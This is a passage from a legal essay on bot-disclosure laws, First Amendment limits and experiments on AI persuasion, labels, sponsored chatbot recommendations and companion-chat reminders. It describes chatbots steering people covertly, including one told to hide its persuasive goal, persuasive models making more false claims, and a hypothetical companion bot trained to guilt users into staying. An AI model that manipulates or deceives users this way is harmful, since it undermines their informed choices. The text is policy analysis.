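An investigator could chat with Megan and then make the dealer reveal how he runs his sales chat. On social media, the state may not know who runs an account. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cites researchers who used advanced AI models to run accounts that the major platforms neither detected nor removed. In the last quarter of 2024, Meta acted against 1.4 billion accounts it judged fake, far more than any prosecutor could examine. Lamo and Calo warned that if the state demands the name behind a suspicious account, it risks unmasking a human critic.

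California is trying to improve its ability to investigate. Its attorney general announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, 2025). The announcement came more than six years after SB 1001 took effect.

### Who may sue, and since when

SB 1001 probably gives individuals no separate right to sue, and New York leaves enforcement of its AI companion law to the attorney general. If these offices are busy with suicides and cyberattacks, nobody else can enforce the notice requirement. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 410* (2025) warned that the bill's new civil penalty could lead to cases that would not otherwise be filed and raise the courts' costs.

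SB 243, by contrast, provides no civil penalties, according to Daily Journal's *SB 243 new safety rules for AI companion chatbots*, so its enforcement depends largely on lawsuits by injured users. A user who was merely not shown a notice may struggle to prove harm. A family whose child has died can show harm, but would have to connect the death to the missing notice. A claim about the chatbot's design or its response to suicidal messages would probably be stronger for the family.

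SB 243 also took effect too late to help in the best-known cases, those of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, who both died before then. Maine's and New York's laws date from late 2025, and nine of the twelve companion laws don't take effect until 2027. These laws are too new for a lack of cases to mean much. SB 1001, however, is more than seven years old, and its lack of cases is probably due mainly to its intent requirement and safe harbor.

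### Colorado's rules and federal pressure

Colorado has begun preparing to enforce its companion law, which does not yet apply. The state's attorney general released proposed rules on August 11, 2026, which Tobey and colleagues think may shape enforcement. Rules like these generally let officials specify what a vague phrase such as "clear and conspicuous" requires before a company has to find out in a lawsuit.

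Federal officials, by contrast, are trying to preempt, or override, state laws on AI. In November 2025 the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025) announced that 36 state attorneys general had written to Congress to oppose a preemption proposal in a defense spending bill. The Trump administration has also pursued preemption through Executive Order 14365, which calls for a national policy on AI. An executive order can't override a state statute by itself, but it can direct federal agencies to look for ways to do so.

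The FTC proposed a policy statement on the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems, partly in response to that order. The agency calls for a "national AI framework" in place of a patchwork of state rules, and says that states such as California and Colorado are considering making companies censor their models' output and add "left-wing ideology".

The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group that generally favors lighter regulation, supports a uniform national policy but doubts the FTC's legal argument. In *ICLE Comments to the FTC on AI Suppression*, the group points out that courts haven't read the FTC Act as preempting state consumer protection law. Federal law can also preempt a state law if nobody could obey both, but the group knows of no state AI law that creates this problem. It expects courts to give the FTC's statement little deference because the statement is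 only guidance.

These objections are especially strong for bot disclosure laws. The FTC complains that states make models less truthful, but a notice that Megan is software makes the chat more truthful. The dealer could give that notice without deceiving anyone, and so without breaking the FTC Act. Congress could still override these laws, which gives states another reason to rely on their general consumer protection laws. A federal law aimed at AI statutes might leave those general laws alone.

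The International Center for Law & Economics also invokes listeners' rights against the FTC. It argues that users have a First Amendment interest in receiving a chatbot's answers, so the agency shouldn't punish a company because officials consider those answers biased. AI companies make the same argument against the states, and it is no weaker against a federal regulator. But it gives a company little help against a rule that only requires it to add a one-sentence, truthful disclosure and leaves the chatbot's answers unchanged.

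### What a court could make of so few cases

A company that challenges a law before anyone enforces it must show a credible threat of enforcement. In *Poe v. Ullman* (1961), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to Connecticut's ban on using contraceptives, largely because the state had hardly ever prosecuted anyone under it. SB 1001's disuse may help explain why no court appears to have ruled on whether a bot disclosure law violates the First Amendment. Newer laws should be easier to challenge, because judges usually assume a state intends to enforce a law it has just passed.

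If a court reviewed SB 1001 or a similar law, the lack of past cases would matter most under *Central Hudson*, because the state would need evidence of the harm. Past cases could have provided good evidence, such as testimony from customers who believed someone like Megan was real and regretted what they bought. The lack of cases would matter less under *Zauderer*, though after *NIFLA* the state needs some proof even there.

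A dealer could also cite *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta*, in which the Court faulted California for collecting charities' donor lists and hardly ever using them. The comparison is flawed because a notice in a chat informs the customer even if no official ever looks at it, while a donor list is of no use until an official reads it.

Under strict scrutiny, the dealer would use the states' own lawsuits against them, arguing that if Florida and Iowa can sue OpenAI under general consumer protection law, a state can punish deceptive sales software the same way without compelling anyone to speak. The Court accepted a similar argument in *Riley*. The state's best answer is that those suits mostly concern dangerous advice and false promises of safety. They don't show that a state can find hidden bots using general law, and a state relying on it would usually act only after a customer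 had been misled.

The record contains no sign that officials have used SB 1001 to expose anonymous critics, but that should give a court little reassurance. In *United States v. Stevens* (2010), the Supreme Court refused to uphold an overly broad law just because the government promised to use it responsibly. The fact that nobody has enforced SB 1001 is even weaker evidence of how a future prosecutor would use it.

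A state could gather better evidence without suing anyone. Investigators could open sales chats with a few hundred retailers in Maine, record how many disclose that the customer is chatting with software, and do the same in a state with no disclosure law. If the Maine retailers disclosed much more often, the state could argue that enforcement cases are rare because businesses obey the law. National retailers that give the same notice everywhere would reduce the difference between the two states, so the comparison should focus on local businesses such as car dealers.

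## Whether disclosure changes what AI persuasion does to people

If the dealer challenged a notice rule under *Central Hudson*, the state would have to show that the rule directly advances a substantial interest. The state would say that interest is protecting customers like the man who bought Megan's warranty. But if customers behave the same whether or not they read "I am an AI," the dealer can fairly question whether the rule advances that interest.

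Whether disclosure works depends on what the legislature wanted it to do. The legislature may have wanted people only to know that they are dealing with an AI, to trust the AI less or buy less from it, or to change their minds less often because of it. Experiments provide far stronger evidence that disclosure makes people aware of the AI than that it makes the AI less persuasive. The evidence on trust and sales is mixed.

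### How persuasive current systems are

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments, in which 76,977 UK adults chatted with one of 19 language models about one of 707 issues in British politics. Most of the models were instructed to persuade the participant, who rated their agreement with a policy before and after the chat. One version of GPT-4o moved opinions by nearly 12 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group. Chatting with a model was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. A month later, 36 to 42 percent of the effect remained among people who had talked to GPT-4o.

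The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence made it 27 percent more persuasive than simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Giving a model personal information about the listener added less than half a point on average. So Megan's remarks about the new baby may have mattered less than they seem to, although a sales chat differs from an argument about policy.

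More persuasive models also tended to be less accurate. The researchers checked 466,769 claims and rated 81 percent of them accurate. But when they told the more persuasive version of GPT-4o to rely on facts, only 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. They estimated that a system with all the most persuasive settings would move opinions by about 16 points and get nearly 30 percent of its claims wrong. The false claims don't seem to have caused the persuasion, since a model told to invent evidence was no more persuasive.

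Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared newer models with skilled people in 18,978 conversations. The AI moved opinions 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did and 4.6 points more than elite debaters did, though the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours. In a separate test, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence, and the AI raised it by 21 pence.

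The AI lost its advantage when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as the debaters did. Among people the researchers surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

The participants were paid volunteers who typically spent 14 minutes in a political chat, which few voters would do for a campaign. After *Bellotti*, a state also can't easily treat persuasion itself as the harm. It could make more of the finding that participants were hardly any more likely to think their partner had lied when more of its claims were false. That is a real problem for listeners, but a notice that the speaker is an AI doesn't tell them which claims to doubt.

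### Whether people know they are dealing with an AI

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans a message by GPT-4o supporting one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants saw a label saying that an expert AI model had written the message, others saw a label saying that a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no label. Of the people who saw the AI label, 94.6 percent believed it. Without a label, only 31 percent thought an AI had written the message, and 39 percent mistakenly thought a person had.

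A label adds much less information when people can easily tell they are talking to an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 UK adults chat with a political chatbot in the week before the EU's notice rule took effect. Between 98 and 99 percent of participants knew they had talked to an AI, whether or not they saw a label. Nearly 30 percent of those who saw no label mistakenly remembered seeing one.

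People may find it harder to recognize a human than an AI. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), 94 percent of participants with an AI adviser correctly identified it, but 53 percent of those with a human adviser also thought they had talked to an AI. If customers start to suspect that everyone is an AI, disclosure could also help them recognize humans, because where sellers reliably label their software, a missing label is some evidence that they are talking to a person.

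Megan probably falls between an unsigned message and an obvious chatbot. It has a woman's name, but it appears in a chat window, where many people now expect software. The dealer could also make it harder to recognize as software, since people rated an AI as more humanlike when Hackenburg, Wagner and their co-authors restricted it to short, slow replies. A state would therefore do well to test the kind of software it wants to regulate, because it would learn little about Megan from a survey about ChatGPT. The differences between these experiments also support a rule like Maine's, which requires notice only where a reasonable consumer may be misled.

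### Whether people buy less

In *Machines versus Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) compared sales calls by chatbots and human workers to test the effect of disclosure. The journal version, *Frontiers: Machines vs. Humans*, reports that a company randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive the calls. Undisclosed chatbots sold as much as proficient workers, but telling customers before the conversation that the caller was a chatbot cut purchases by more than 79.7 percent. Customers considered a chatbot less knowledgeable and less empathetic when they knew what it was. Purchases fell less when the chatbot disclosed its identity late or the customer had used AI before.

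Many more people have used AI since 2019, so the effect of disclosure is probably smaller now. *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design* (Xu, Dai and Yan, 2026) reports a field experiment with 11,000 drivers on a Chinese truck-sharing platform. When the chatbot that called them disclosed that it was a chatbot, their response rate fell by about 11 percent. But responding to a dispatcher isn't the same as buying something, so comparing the two experiments doesn't show how quickly customers have become used to sales bots.

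*Selling in the Wild* (2026), a newer trial of AI sales agents on real websites, can't measure the effect of disclosure. Both agents identified themselves as AI in their greetings, partly to comply with California's bot disclosure law, so there was no comparison group of customers who didn't get the notice. The trial does show that some sellers follow the law without prosecutors stepping in.

The 2019 result could help a state prove that a hidden AI identity is material, since a fact that stops about four in five sales plainly matters to buyers. But the dealer could use the same figure to show how heavily the rule burdens him. He could add that customers were acting on prejudice, since the undisclosed chatbots had sold as well as good human workers. That complaint is reasonable, but customers are entitled to choose whom they buy from, even for reasons a seller finds silly. Losing a sale because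 the buyer learned a short, true fact is also a different burden from the one the Supreme Court objected to in *NIFLA*, where a notice would have drowned out the center's own message.

### Whether people trust it less

The evidence on trust is less consistent. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of earlier research, describes experiments in which people rated vaccine messages and arguments lower when they carried an AI label. In another experiment it describes, disclosure made little difference to messages tailored to the reader's personality. Gallegos and her co-authors found that their label didn't significantly change how accurate people thought the message was. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that theirs had little or no effect on how warmly people felt toward the chatbot.

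To find out whether a label reduces persuasion, researchers have to measure opinions before and after people see the labeled message. Low ratings of the source would not show that the label protects anyone, because people can dislike a source and still accept its argument.

### Whether the AI changes fewer minds

By that measure, labels have had very little effect in most recent experiments. Gallegos and colleagues found that the messages shifted support for the policies by 9.74 points on average, and that the AI label made a difference of about a tenth of a point compared with no label. They had chosen policies on which few people held firm views, to give a label a good chance of mattering.

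Rauchfleisch and Jungherr got the same result with a live conversation. Their chatbot moved opinions by 12.6 points without a label and 13.1 with one, and their statistical test ruled out a label effect larger than 3.7 points in either direction. Almost 98 percent of participants who saw the label recalled it correctly, but it told most of them something they already knew.

That explanation doesn't cover experiments in which people believed they were talking to a person. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, had a chatbot argue with 955 people about a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief. The chatbot reduced people's confidence in their beliefs about equally whether they were told it was an AI or an "expert". Only 45 percent of the "expert" group clearly described their partner as human, but leaving out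 those who suspected an AI didn't change the result.

*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande et al., 2026) found a large difference with a similar design. The chatbot argued against Covid-19 conspiracy theories. People's confidence in the theory fell by about 7 points when the researchers called the chatbot an AI, and by about 13 when they passed it off as a person, such as a journalist. Participants also thought the supposed human was more neutral. The researchers suggest that people pay more attention to the source when their health is at stake, and that people have become warier of AI.

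The gap may be somewhat exaggerated. The researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that they were talking to a human, and people who are hard to fool may also be hard to persuade. The excluded participants' beliefs beforehand were similar to those of the other participants, but they could still have been harder to persuade.

Ballot and her co-authors compared a chatbot labeled as AI with one that falsely claimed to be human, not with one that didn't say what it was. If their result holds up, it therefore supports a ban on chatbots claiming to be human, like Washington's, more directly than it supports a required notice. The experiment also shows that a label can do harm, because the chatbot was correcting falsehoods and people who knew it was an AI learned less from it. A notice rule would apply to accurate chatbots as well as misleading ones.

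### Telling people what the AI is trying to do

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed a third group the AI label together with the chatbot's actual instructions, which named the position it would argue for, described its method and told it to hide its goal. The chatbot moved this group's opinions by 6.3 points, about half as much as the other groups'. People in this group also argued back more and rated the conversation as more manipulative.

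This is the best evidence that some disclosure can reduce AI persuasion, but it is unclear which part of the notice worked. All participants had heard that the chat came from a campaign promoting the policy, so they already had some idea of its purpose. The instruction to hide the goal may have put them off more than the goal itself did. A campaign subject to a disclosure rule could delete that instruction, and its notice might then have much less effect.

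Information about a model's politics may also make people more guarded. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, participants who received the stronger of two treatments about bias rated the model as less persuasive and trusted AI chatbots less. But a state would struggle to require a notice that a chatbot is biased, because companies would dispute the claim and *Zauderer* covers only uncontroversial facts.

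Even telling shoppers plainly that a chatbot has a commercial purpose doesn't reliably protect them. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book from a catalog in which a random fifth of the titles were sponsored. When a search page put sponsored books near the top, 22.4 percent of people chose one. When a chatbot actively promoted those books, 61.2 percent did. When the chatbot came with a warning and "Sponsored" labels, 55.5 percent did, a difference that could be due to chance.

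The labels did help people recognize the promotion, raising their average score for identifying promoted books from 17.9 to 35.1 percent, which is still low for labeled products. When the chatbot recommends a warranty because the seller paid for placement, disclosure may tell the buyer about the payment without changing what he buys. Some of those buyers may be content. When Salvi and colleagues revealed which books were sponsored and let people swap their choice for a dollar, the share who kept their book fell by only about 5 percentage points.

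The more a notice reduces persuasion, the more a judge may see it as a handicap on one side of a political argument. If the taxpayers' group had to publish its software's instructions before arguing about the school bond, it could cite the British experiment as proof that the state had halved the persuasive effect of its speech. It would compare itself to the fundraisers in *Riley*, who had to begin with a fact that made donors hang up.

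### Reminders in companion chats

New York's three-hour reminders for companion chatbots are mainly meant to prevent dependence. Nobody seems to have published a randomized test of whether such reminders work. The most direct criticism is an opinion paper by Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, summarized in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots could be harmful, researchers say*. They point to studies in which people formed strong attachments to chatbots while knowing they were talking to chatbots.

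They also think reminders could deepen attachment. Some people confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and so won't judge them or gossip about them. A reminder of this might encourage them to share more, and confiding tends to make people feel closer. In *Ask the expert* (Higley, 2026), Campos-Castillo adds that reminders could sadden people who feel they have nobody else. She fears that in the most extreme cases, someone might consider suicide as a way to join the chatbot in its own reality.

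A participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of companion chatbots, described the sadness Campos-Castillo has in mind. She had been talking to a chatbot about possibly losing her boyfriend, and said, "I feel sad that I'm talking to an AI", because it felt as though she had no one else to turn to. One person's comment can't show how common the feeling is, or that a reminder would have made it worse. The warning about suicide is even more speculative. But timed reminders appear whether a user is playing a game or grieving, so one could easily arrive at a bad moment.

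The lack of evidence hurts the state more than the company, because the state has to justify the rule. In *Brown*, the video game case, the Supreme Court rejected California's research on violent games because it showed correlation rather than causation. A state defending reminders has even less evidence. It also can't rely much on the experiments on labels, which mostly involved adults in a single short conversation, because California's reminders are for children, who may talk to the same chatbot for months.

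### Whether knowing is enough

Supporters of disclosure can reply that people benefit from knowing what they are talking to even if it doesn't change their opinions. *Disclosure By Design* (Gausen and Wallbridge, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that people who mistake an AI for a person may share sensitive information, trust its advice too much or fall for fraud. The car buyer's remark about his baby is a mild example of the first risk. The paper recommends that chatbots always admit to being AI when asked, which would let people check without interrupting a role-play.

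The experiments on opinions also don't measure one of the main uses of a notice, which is to let people leave the conversation. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr required everyone to exchange at least two messages with the chatbot, so their study can't count voters who would see a notice and close the window before then. They acknowledge that real people could ignore a campaign's chatbot or stop sooner.

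Courts have accepted an interest in knowing the source of speech only in some settings. The Supreme Court found it enough to justify requiring disclosure in *Citizens United*, without asking for proof that anyone voted differently, and in *Meese v. Keene*, which involved Canadian films. The interest was not enough in *McIntyre*, which involved unsigned leaflets, or in the milk labeling case. No court seems to have decided how these cases apply to an interest in knowing that a speaker is an AI.

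A state would therefore do better to defend disclosure as a way to correct mistakes about who is talking than as a way to make AI less persuasive. The experiments mostly contradict the claim that disclosure makes AI less persuasive, and under *Bellotti* and *Sorrell* that goal is a poor reason for regulating truthful speech anyway. The case for correcting mistakes has good support wherever people really are mistaken.

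The state also needs evidence that the mistake changes what customers do. Without this requirement, the dealer could rightly object that the test is too easy, since every notice informs people of whatever it says. The 2019 sales calls provide some evidence, but a judge would reasonably want something newer.

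## Limits on AI persuasion that go beyond disclosure

A notice that Megan is software does not change the rest of the sales pitch. A state that wants to change the rest must contend with the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Sorrell v. IMS Health Inc.* (2011), which concerned a sales method much like Megan's.

Vermont restricted drug companies' use of prescription records after its legislature found that the records let salespeople adapt their presentations to each doctor's preferences and attitudes. The legislature also complained that marketing goals were "often in conflict with the goals of the state".

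Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for six justices, used those findings against Vermont. Researchers, insurers, journalists and the state itself could still use the records, so he concluded that the law burdened only speakers whose message Vermont disliked. He noted that some doctors found the tailored visits very helpful. Kennedy reasoned that if marketing changed what doctors prescribed, it did so because they found it persuasive, and "the fear that speech might persuade provides no lawful basis for quieting it". He thought the law would fail even under the less strict test for commercial speech. Justice Stephen Breyer and two other dissenters saw the law as an ordinary business regulation that only deprived companies of some useful data.

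The *Sorrell* opinion leaves states some room. Kennedy made an exception for "circumstances far from those presented here". The audience in that case consisted of doctors, whom he considered sophisticated, and Vermont had never claimed that the salespeople misled them. He also suggested that Vermont might have had a stronger case if it had allowed the records to be disclosed in only a few narrow circumstances. Following that suggestion, a state could limit how any business uses the personal details in a chat, whether for sales, research or product design. Such a law might not reduce persuasion much, though, since personal details made the chatbots in the British political experiments only slightly more persuasive.

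### Misleading sales talk

The First Amendment doesn't protect misleading commercial speech, so a state may ban it outright. Megan's human name is the most obvious target. In *Friedman v. Rogers* (1979), the Supreme Court let Texas forbid optometrists to practice under trade names, partly because customers might keep relying on a name after the optometrist they trusted had left. A state could argue that a human name on sales software misleads people in a similar way.

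The dealer would respond by citing *In re R.M.J.* (1982), in which the Court said that a state may not completely ban information that is only potentially misleading if the seller could present it without deceiving anyone. "Megan, an AI assistant" would deceive few people, so a court might require the dealer to add the description but let him keep the name.

A state can also punish a fake deadline or an invented repair statistic. But everything Megan wrote about the warranty was true, and the Court has only occasionally let states limit truthful sales pitches. Its cases about lawyers' letters give some idea of how it might treat Megan's messages. In *Shapero v. Kentucky Bar Association* (1988), the Court protected a lawyer who wanted to write to homeowners facing foreclosure, because a reader can put a letter aside. In *Florida Bar v. Went For It* (1995), five justices upheld a rule that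 made lawyers wait 30 days before writing to accident victims and their families. Florida had evidence that many people found the early letters intrusive.

The car buyer can close a chat window about as easily as he can throw away a letter, although a letter can't answer his objections. Requiring software to wait a short time before approaching people who have just suffered a loss would therefore be easier to defend than a general ban on mentioning customers' worries.

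A state could also regulate the sale instead of the conversation. A federal rule gives people three business days to cancel many purchases from door-to-door sellers. If a state gave the same right to anyone who buys through an AI sales chat, Megan's customer could reconsider the warranty after the midnight deadline passed. The dealer would have a weak free speech objection, because the law would change only the contract. Neither approach would help a state limit a political chatbot, because a voter can't cancel a vote and the rule about misleading commercial speech doesn't apply to campaigns.

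### Manipulation as a separate harm

Norton argued in 2021 that manipulation can hurt people in ways that coercion and deception don't, and that governments have a strong enough interest in preventing those harms to justify carefully tailored rules. Suppose a betting company uses software to message a man who is trying to give up gambling, at the hour when he usually gives in, with a truthful reminder that he has a free bet waiting. He has a reasonable complaint even though the company hasn't threatened or lied to him.

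Norton thinks courts could plausibly treat some of these practices as conduct, because collecting data and running algorithms are actions rather than expression. She also considers what follows if courts treat them as speech, which seems wise for practices that consist largely of words.

The gambler's case is convincing, but it is hard to write a statute that covers him without restricting ordinary salesmanship. If manipulation means influence that people don't notice, the statute would cover background music in a shop. If it means exploiting a weakness, somebody has to decide what counts as one, and a new father's fear of a breakdown is also a sensible reason to buy a warranty. Regret is easier to measure, but most of the shoppers who chose sponsored books in the experiment by Salvi and colleagues kept them even when offered a dollar to swap. A company could also challenge a loosely worded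 ban as unconstitutionally vague, because a law has to give fair notice of what it forbids.

The old contract doctrine of undue influence offers a more precise model. In *Odorizzi v. Bloomfield School District* (1966), California school officials visited a teacher at home soon after police had arrested him, when he hadn't slept for 40 hours. They told him to resign at once and said he had no time to consult a lawyer. A state appeals court let him try to undo the resignation, and it listed signs of excessive pressure, such as an unusual time or place, a demand to finish immediately and the absence of independent advice. The gambler would have a stronger case under that test than Megan's customer, who would probably lose because he was shopping for a car and could have left the chat or called a friend.

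A state would be safer staying close to such a doctrine. In *Chiles*, the U.S. Supreme Court said it was especially reluctant to reduce protection for new categories of speech, and it refused to combine several old legal traditions into one broad exception. A general ban on "manipulation" would invite the same objection.

### Europe's ban on manipulative AI

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if three conditions are met. The technique must have the aim or effect of materially distorting a person's behavior by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and it must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

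A related ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. This ban, too, applies only when a system materially distorts people's behavior and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. Companies that break either ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, generally whichever is higher.

These conditions exclude many doubtful cases. A man who pays $2,900 for a warranty he might have wanted anyway has probably not suffered significant harm, and the Act's preamble says that common and lawful advertising practices are not in themselves manipulative. The betting software is a more plausible violation, especially if it ruins someone. But the conditions also require a regulator to prove a great deal, including what the person would have decided without the technique, which is difficult to show for one conversation.

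An American state that copied Article 5 would still face a First Amendment challenge, because officials would have to read the messages to apply the law. But the state could argue that the law punishes damage to people's judgment, which Vermont never tried to show in *Sorrell*. That argument would be strongest for a law limited to sales. If the law covered political campaigns, officials would have to decide which appeals impaired voters' judgment, and few judges would trust them to do that.

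### What the TikTok case left open

The federal government came closest to defending a limit on covert manipulation in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), a U.S. Supreme Court case about a law that would in effect ban TikTok unless its Chinese parent company gave up control. The government gave two national security reasons for the law, that China could collect sensitive data about 170 million American users and that it could secretly change what they saw. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., assumed that strict scrutiny applied, found both reasons compelling, and upheld the law.

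The Supreme Court also upheld the law, but it relied on the data collection justification. Because that justification was unrelated to the content of anyone's videos, the Court treated the law as content-neutral and applied intermediate scrutiny. It concluded that Congress would have passed the law for that reason alone, so it did not decide whether preventing covert manipulation can justify a burden on speech. It also left open whether the First Amendment applied to the law, although it recognized that an effective ban would burden users, who had claimed a right to receive information and ideas.

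SCOTUSblog reports that Justice Neil Gorsuch thought the Court was right not to endorse the government's interest in preventing covert manipulation of content. He wrote that some people would call the same practice editorial discretion. Newspapers, for example, seldom explain why they put one story on the front page and leave out another. By The Daily Signal's account, he doubted that the law was content-neutral but would have upheld it even under strict scrutiny because of concerns about data.

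A state trying to stop a chatbot company from secretly steering its users could still cite the appeals court's opinion. But that opinion concerned a foreign adversary, and the Supreme Court stressed that its own ruling was narrow. Like *Sorrell*, the case suggests that a government has better prospects regulating companies' use of personal data than regulating their speech.

### Design and content in a chatbot

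Legislators would like to regulate the design of chatbots without regulating speech, much as states require seat belts in cars. This makes some sense for social media, because autoplay and endless scrolling work the same way whether a feed shows recipes or political speeches. But even there, courts don't always accept the distinction between design and content. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2025), the Ninth Circuit let California go ahead with most of its limits on personalized feeds for minors while the case continued, but it blocked a rule that hid "like" counts from them by default because it considered that rule content-based.

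A chatbot's product is mostly text, so users encounter its design as words. Suppose a company trains a companion chatbot to keep people talking, and the chatbot learns to write "Don't go yet, I get lonely" whenever a user says goodnight. The company made a design choice when it decided what to reward in training, but that choice reaches the user as a sentence. In *Garcia*, the judge allowed claims about the app's design but set aside the ideas its characters expressed, and it is hard to say whether the goodnight message counts as design or as an expressed idea.

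Limits on AI persuasion differ in what an official would have to examine to prove a violation. For a limit on minors' time, the official would check a log. For a rule against training a chatbot to prolong conversations, the official would inspect the company's training records and wouldn't need to read any conversations. For a ban on messages that make users feel guilty about leaving, however, the official would have to read the messages and judge their tone.

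The training rule is the most promising of these for a state worried about persuasion. It addresses the cause of the goodnight message and leaves the chatbot free to discuss anything. The company could object, as Barthold does, that deciding which answers to reward is an editorial choice. But *Moody* left open whether the First Amendment protects feeds whose algorithms respond only to users' behavior, and a model that learns from how long people stay looks rather similar. A state would weaken its position if it adopted the rule because it disliked particular things chatbots said.

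After *Chiles*, calling a rule about words a "design standard" won't be enough.

### Duties of loyalty after *Chiles*

Lawyers, doctors and financial advisers owe their clients a duty of loyalty. Some scholars, notably Jack Balkin of Yale, would impose similar duties on companies that people trust with personal information. These duties seem to suit companies whose chatbots give medical or financial advice, since users tell the chatbots private things and often can't check their answers.

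*Chiles* makes such duties harder to defend. Colorado argued that states have always been able to forbid substandard care, even when the care consists of talking. Gorsuch, writing for the Supreme Court, addressed each of the state's examples. He wrote that licensing laws traditionally set qualifications and didn't dictate a professional's opinions. Informed-consent rules accompany a physical procedure that would be an assault without the patient's agreement. In malpractice suits, patients have to prove that a breach of duty injured them, which leaves professionals some freedom to give unorthodox advice. The Court sent the case back for lower courts to apply a stricter test.

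The Bloomberg Government commentary *Conversion Therapy Ruling Radically Upends Professional Standards* argues that the decision greatly reduces the professions' authority over what their members tell clients. That is a fair description of its effect on rules that forbid an opinion. But Gorsuch spoke well of malpractice law, so a state could probably still let users sue an AI company whose bad advice injured them. Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, also wrote that a law restricting a subject without taking sides would raise "a different and more difficult question".

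A duty of loyalty can meet Kagan's condition. For example, a state could forbid a financial chatbot from recommending investments in return for payment from their sellers. The rule would apply equally to shares, bonds and gold. A rule against ever recommending gold would be much more vulnerable, even if most experts agreed with it.

Loyalty is harder to define for a companion chatbot. If a lonely user wants to talk until four in the morning, a loyal chatbot might keep him company or might tell him to go to bed. A legislature that chose for him would be deciding what is good for an adult, and the Court has rejected that paternalism in advertising cases. A state could more safely require the company to keep promises it made to the user or to honor a limit he set.

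### What states may do for children

States can do more to protect children, but children also have free speech rights. In *Brown*, the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling or renting violent video games to minors. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that a state has no "free-floating power to restrict the ideas to which children may be exposed". He found no American tradition of keeping depictions of violence from children, and cited the violence in fairy tales such as Hansel and Gretel.

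The Court treats sexual material differently from other speech, and has long let states keep some of it from minors even when adults may see it. *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025) concerned a Texas law that made websites check visitors' ages if more than a third of their content was sexual material harmful to minors. Six justices upheld the law under intermediate scrutiny, reasoning that minors had no right to this material and that the age check burdened adults only incidentally. A state that wants age checks for other kinds of speech can't assume that courts will apply the same lenient test.

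Ohio takes a different approach by requiring social media companies to get a parent's consent before a child under 16 opens an account. A trial judge had permanently blocked the law, but a divided Sixth Circuit panel reversed that judgment in *NetChoice, LLC v. Yost* in June 2026.

Judge Eric Clay thought the law was content-based, partly because it exempted comment sections on news sites, but found that it survived strict scrutiny. He distinguished *Brown* because Ohio hadn't restricted which ideas children could see. He also thought Ohio had better evidence than California had offered, including a warning from the U.S. Surgeon General, though he acknowledged that most of the research showed only correlation. Neither of his colleagues joined him on this. Judge Alice Batchelder doubted that strict scrutiny was appropriate, but ruled only that NetChoice hadn't done the analysis that *Moody*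 requires for a challenge to an entire law. Judge Kevin Ritz would have struck the law down. The decision is therefore weak authority that such laws pass strict scrutiny.

Clay and Batchelder agreed that NetChoice couldn't assert the rights of its members' young users. Clay cited an estimate that six platforms earned nearly $11 billion in a year from advertising to American minors. He thought companies with that much at stake would argue for a broad right of access even if it harmed the children, and that a well-informed child might prefer the law's protection. He contrasted this with a shop making a single sale to a customer.

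This reasoning seriously threatens the chatbot company's argument in *Garcia*, where the judge let it rely on its users' rights. Clay called the Ohio situation unique, but a companion chatbot seems to fit his description at least as well as a social media feed does. If other courts agree with him, AI companies could lose their listener argument in cases about children but keep it in cases about adults. The companies could still claim rights as speakers, and a teenager who objected to a law could sue on her own behalf.

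Calvert (2026), in *Flawed Appellate Decision Upholding an Online Parental-Consent Mandate Merits Reversal*, calls the ruling an unusual setback for the trade group NetChoice. NetChoice objects that Ohio's parental-consent law makes all Ohioans give up sensitive personal data before they can share and receive information online. Ohio's lawyer told the trial court that companies may rely on the age a user reports. That weakens the objection, but it also lets children avoid the law by lying about their age.

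### New York's twelve "unsafe" features

Unlike Ohio's law, which regulates how a child gets an account, New York's regulates what a chatbot says once the child is using it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) on October 28, 2026. The bill had passed the Assembly unanimously despite opposition from technology and business groups, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and lets the attorney general seek up to $25,000 per violation.

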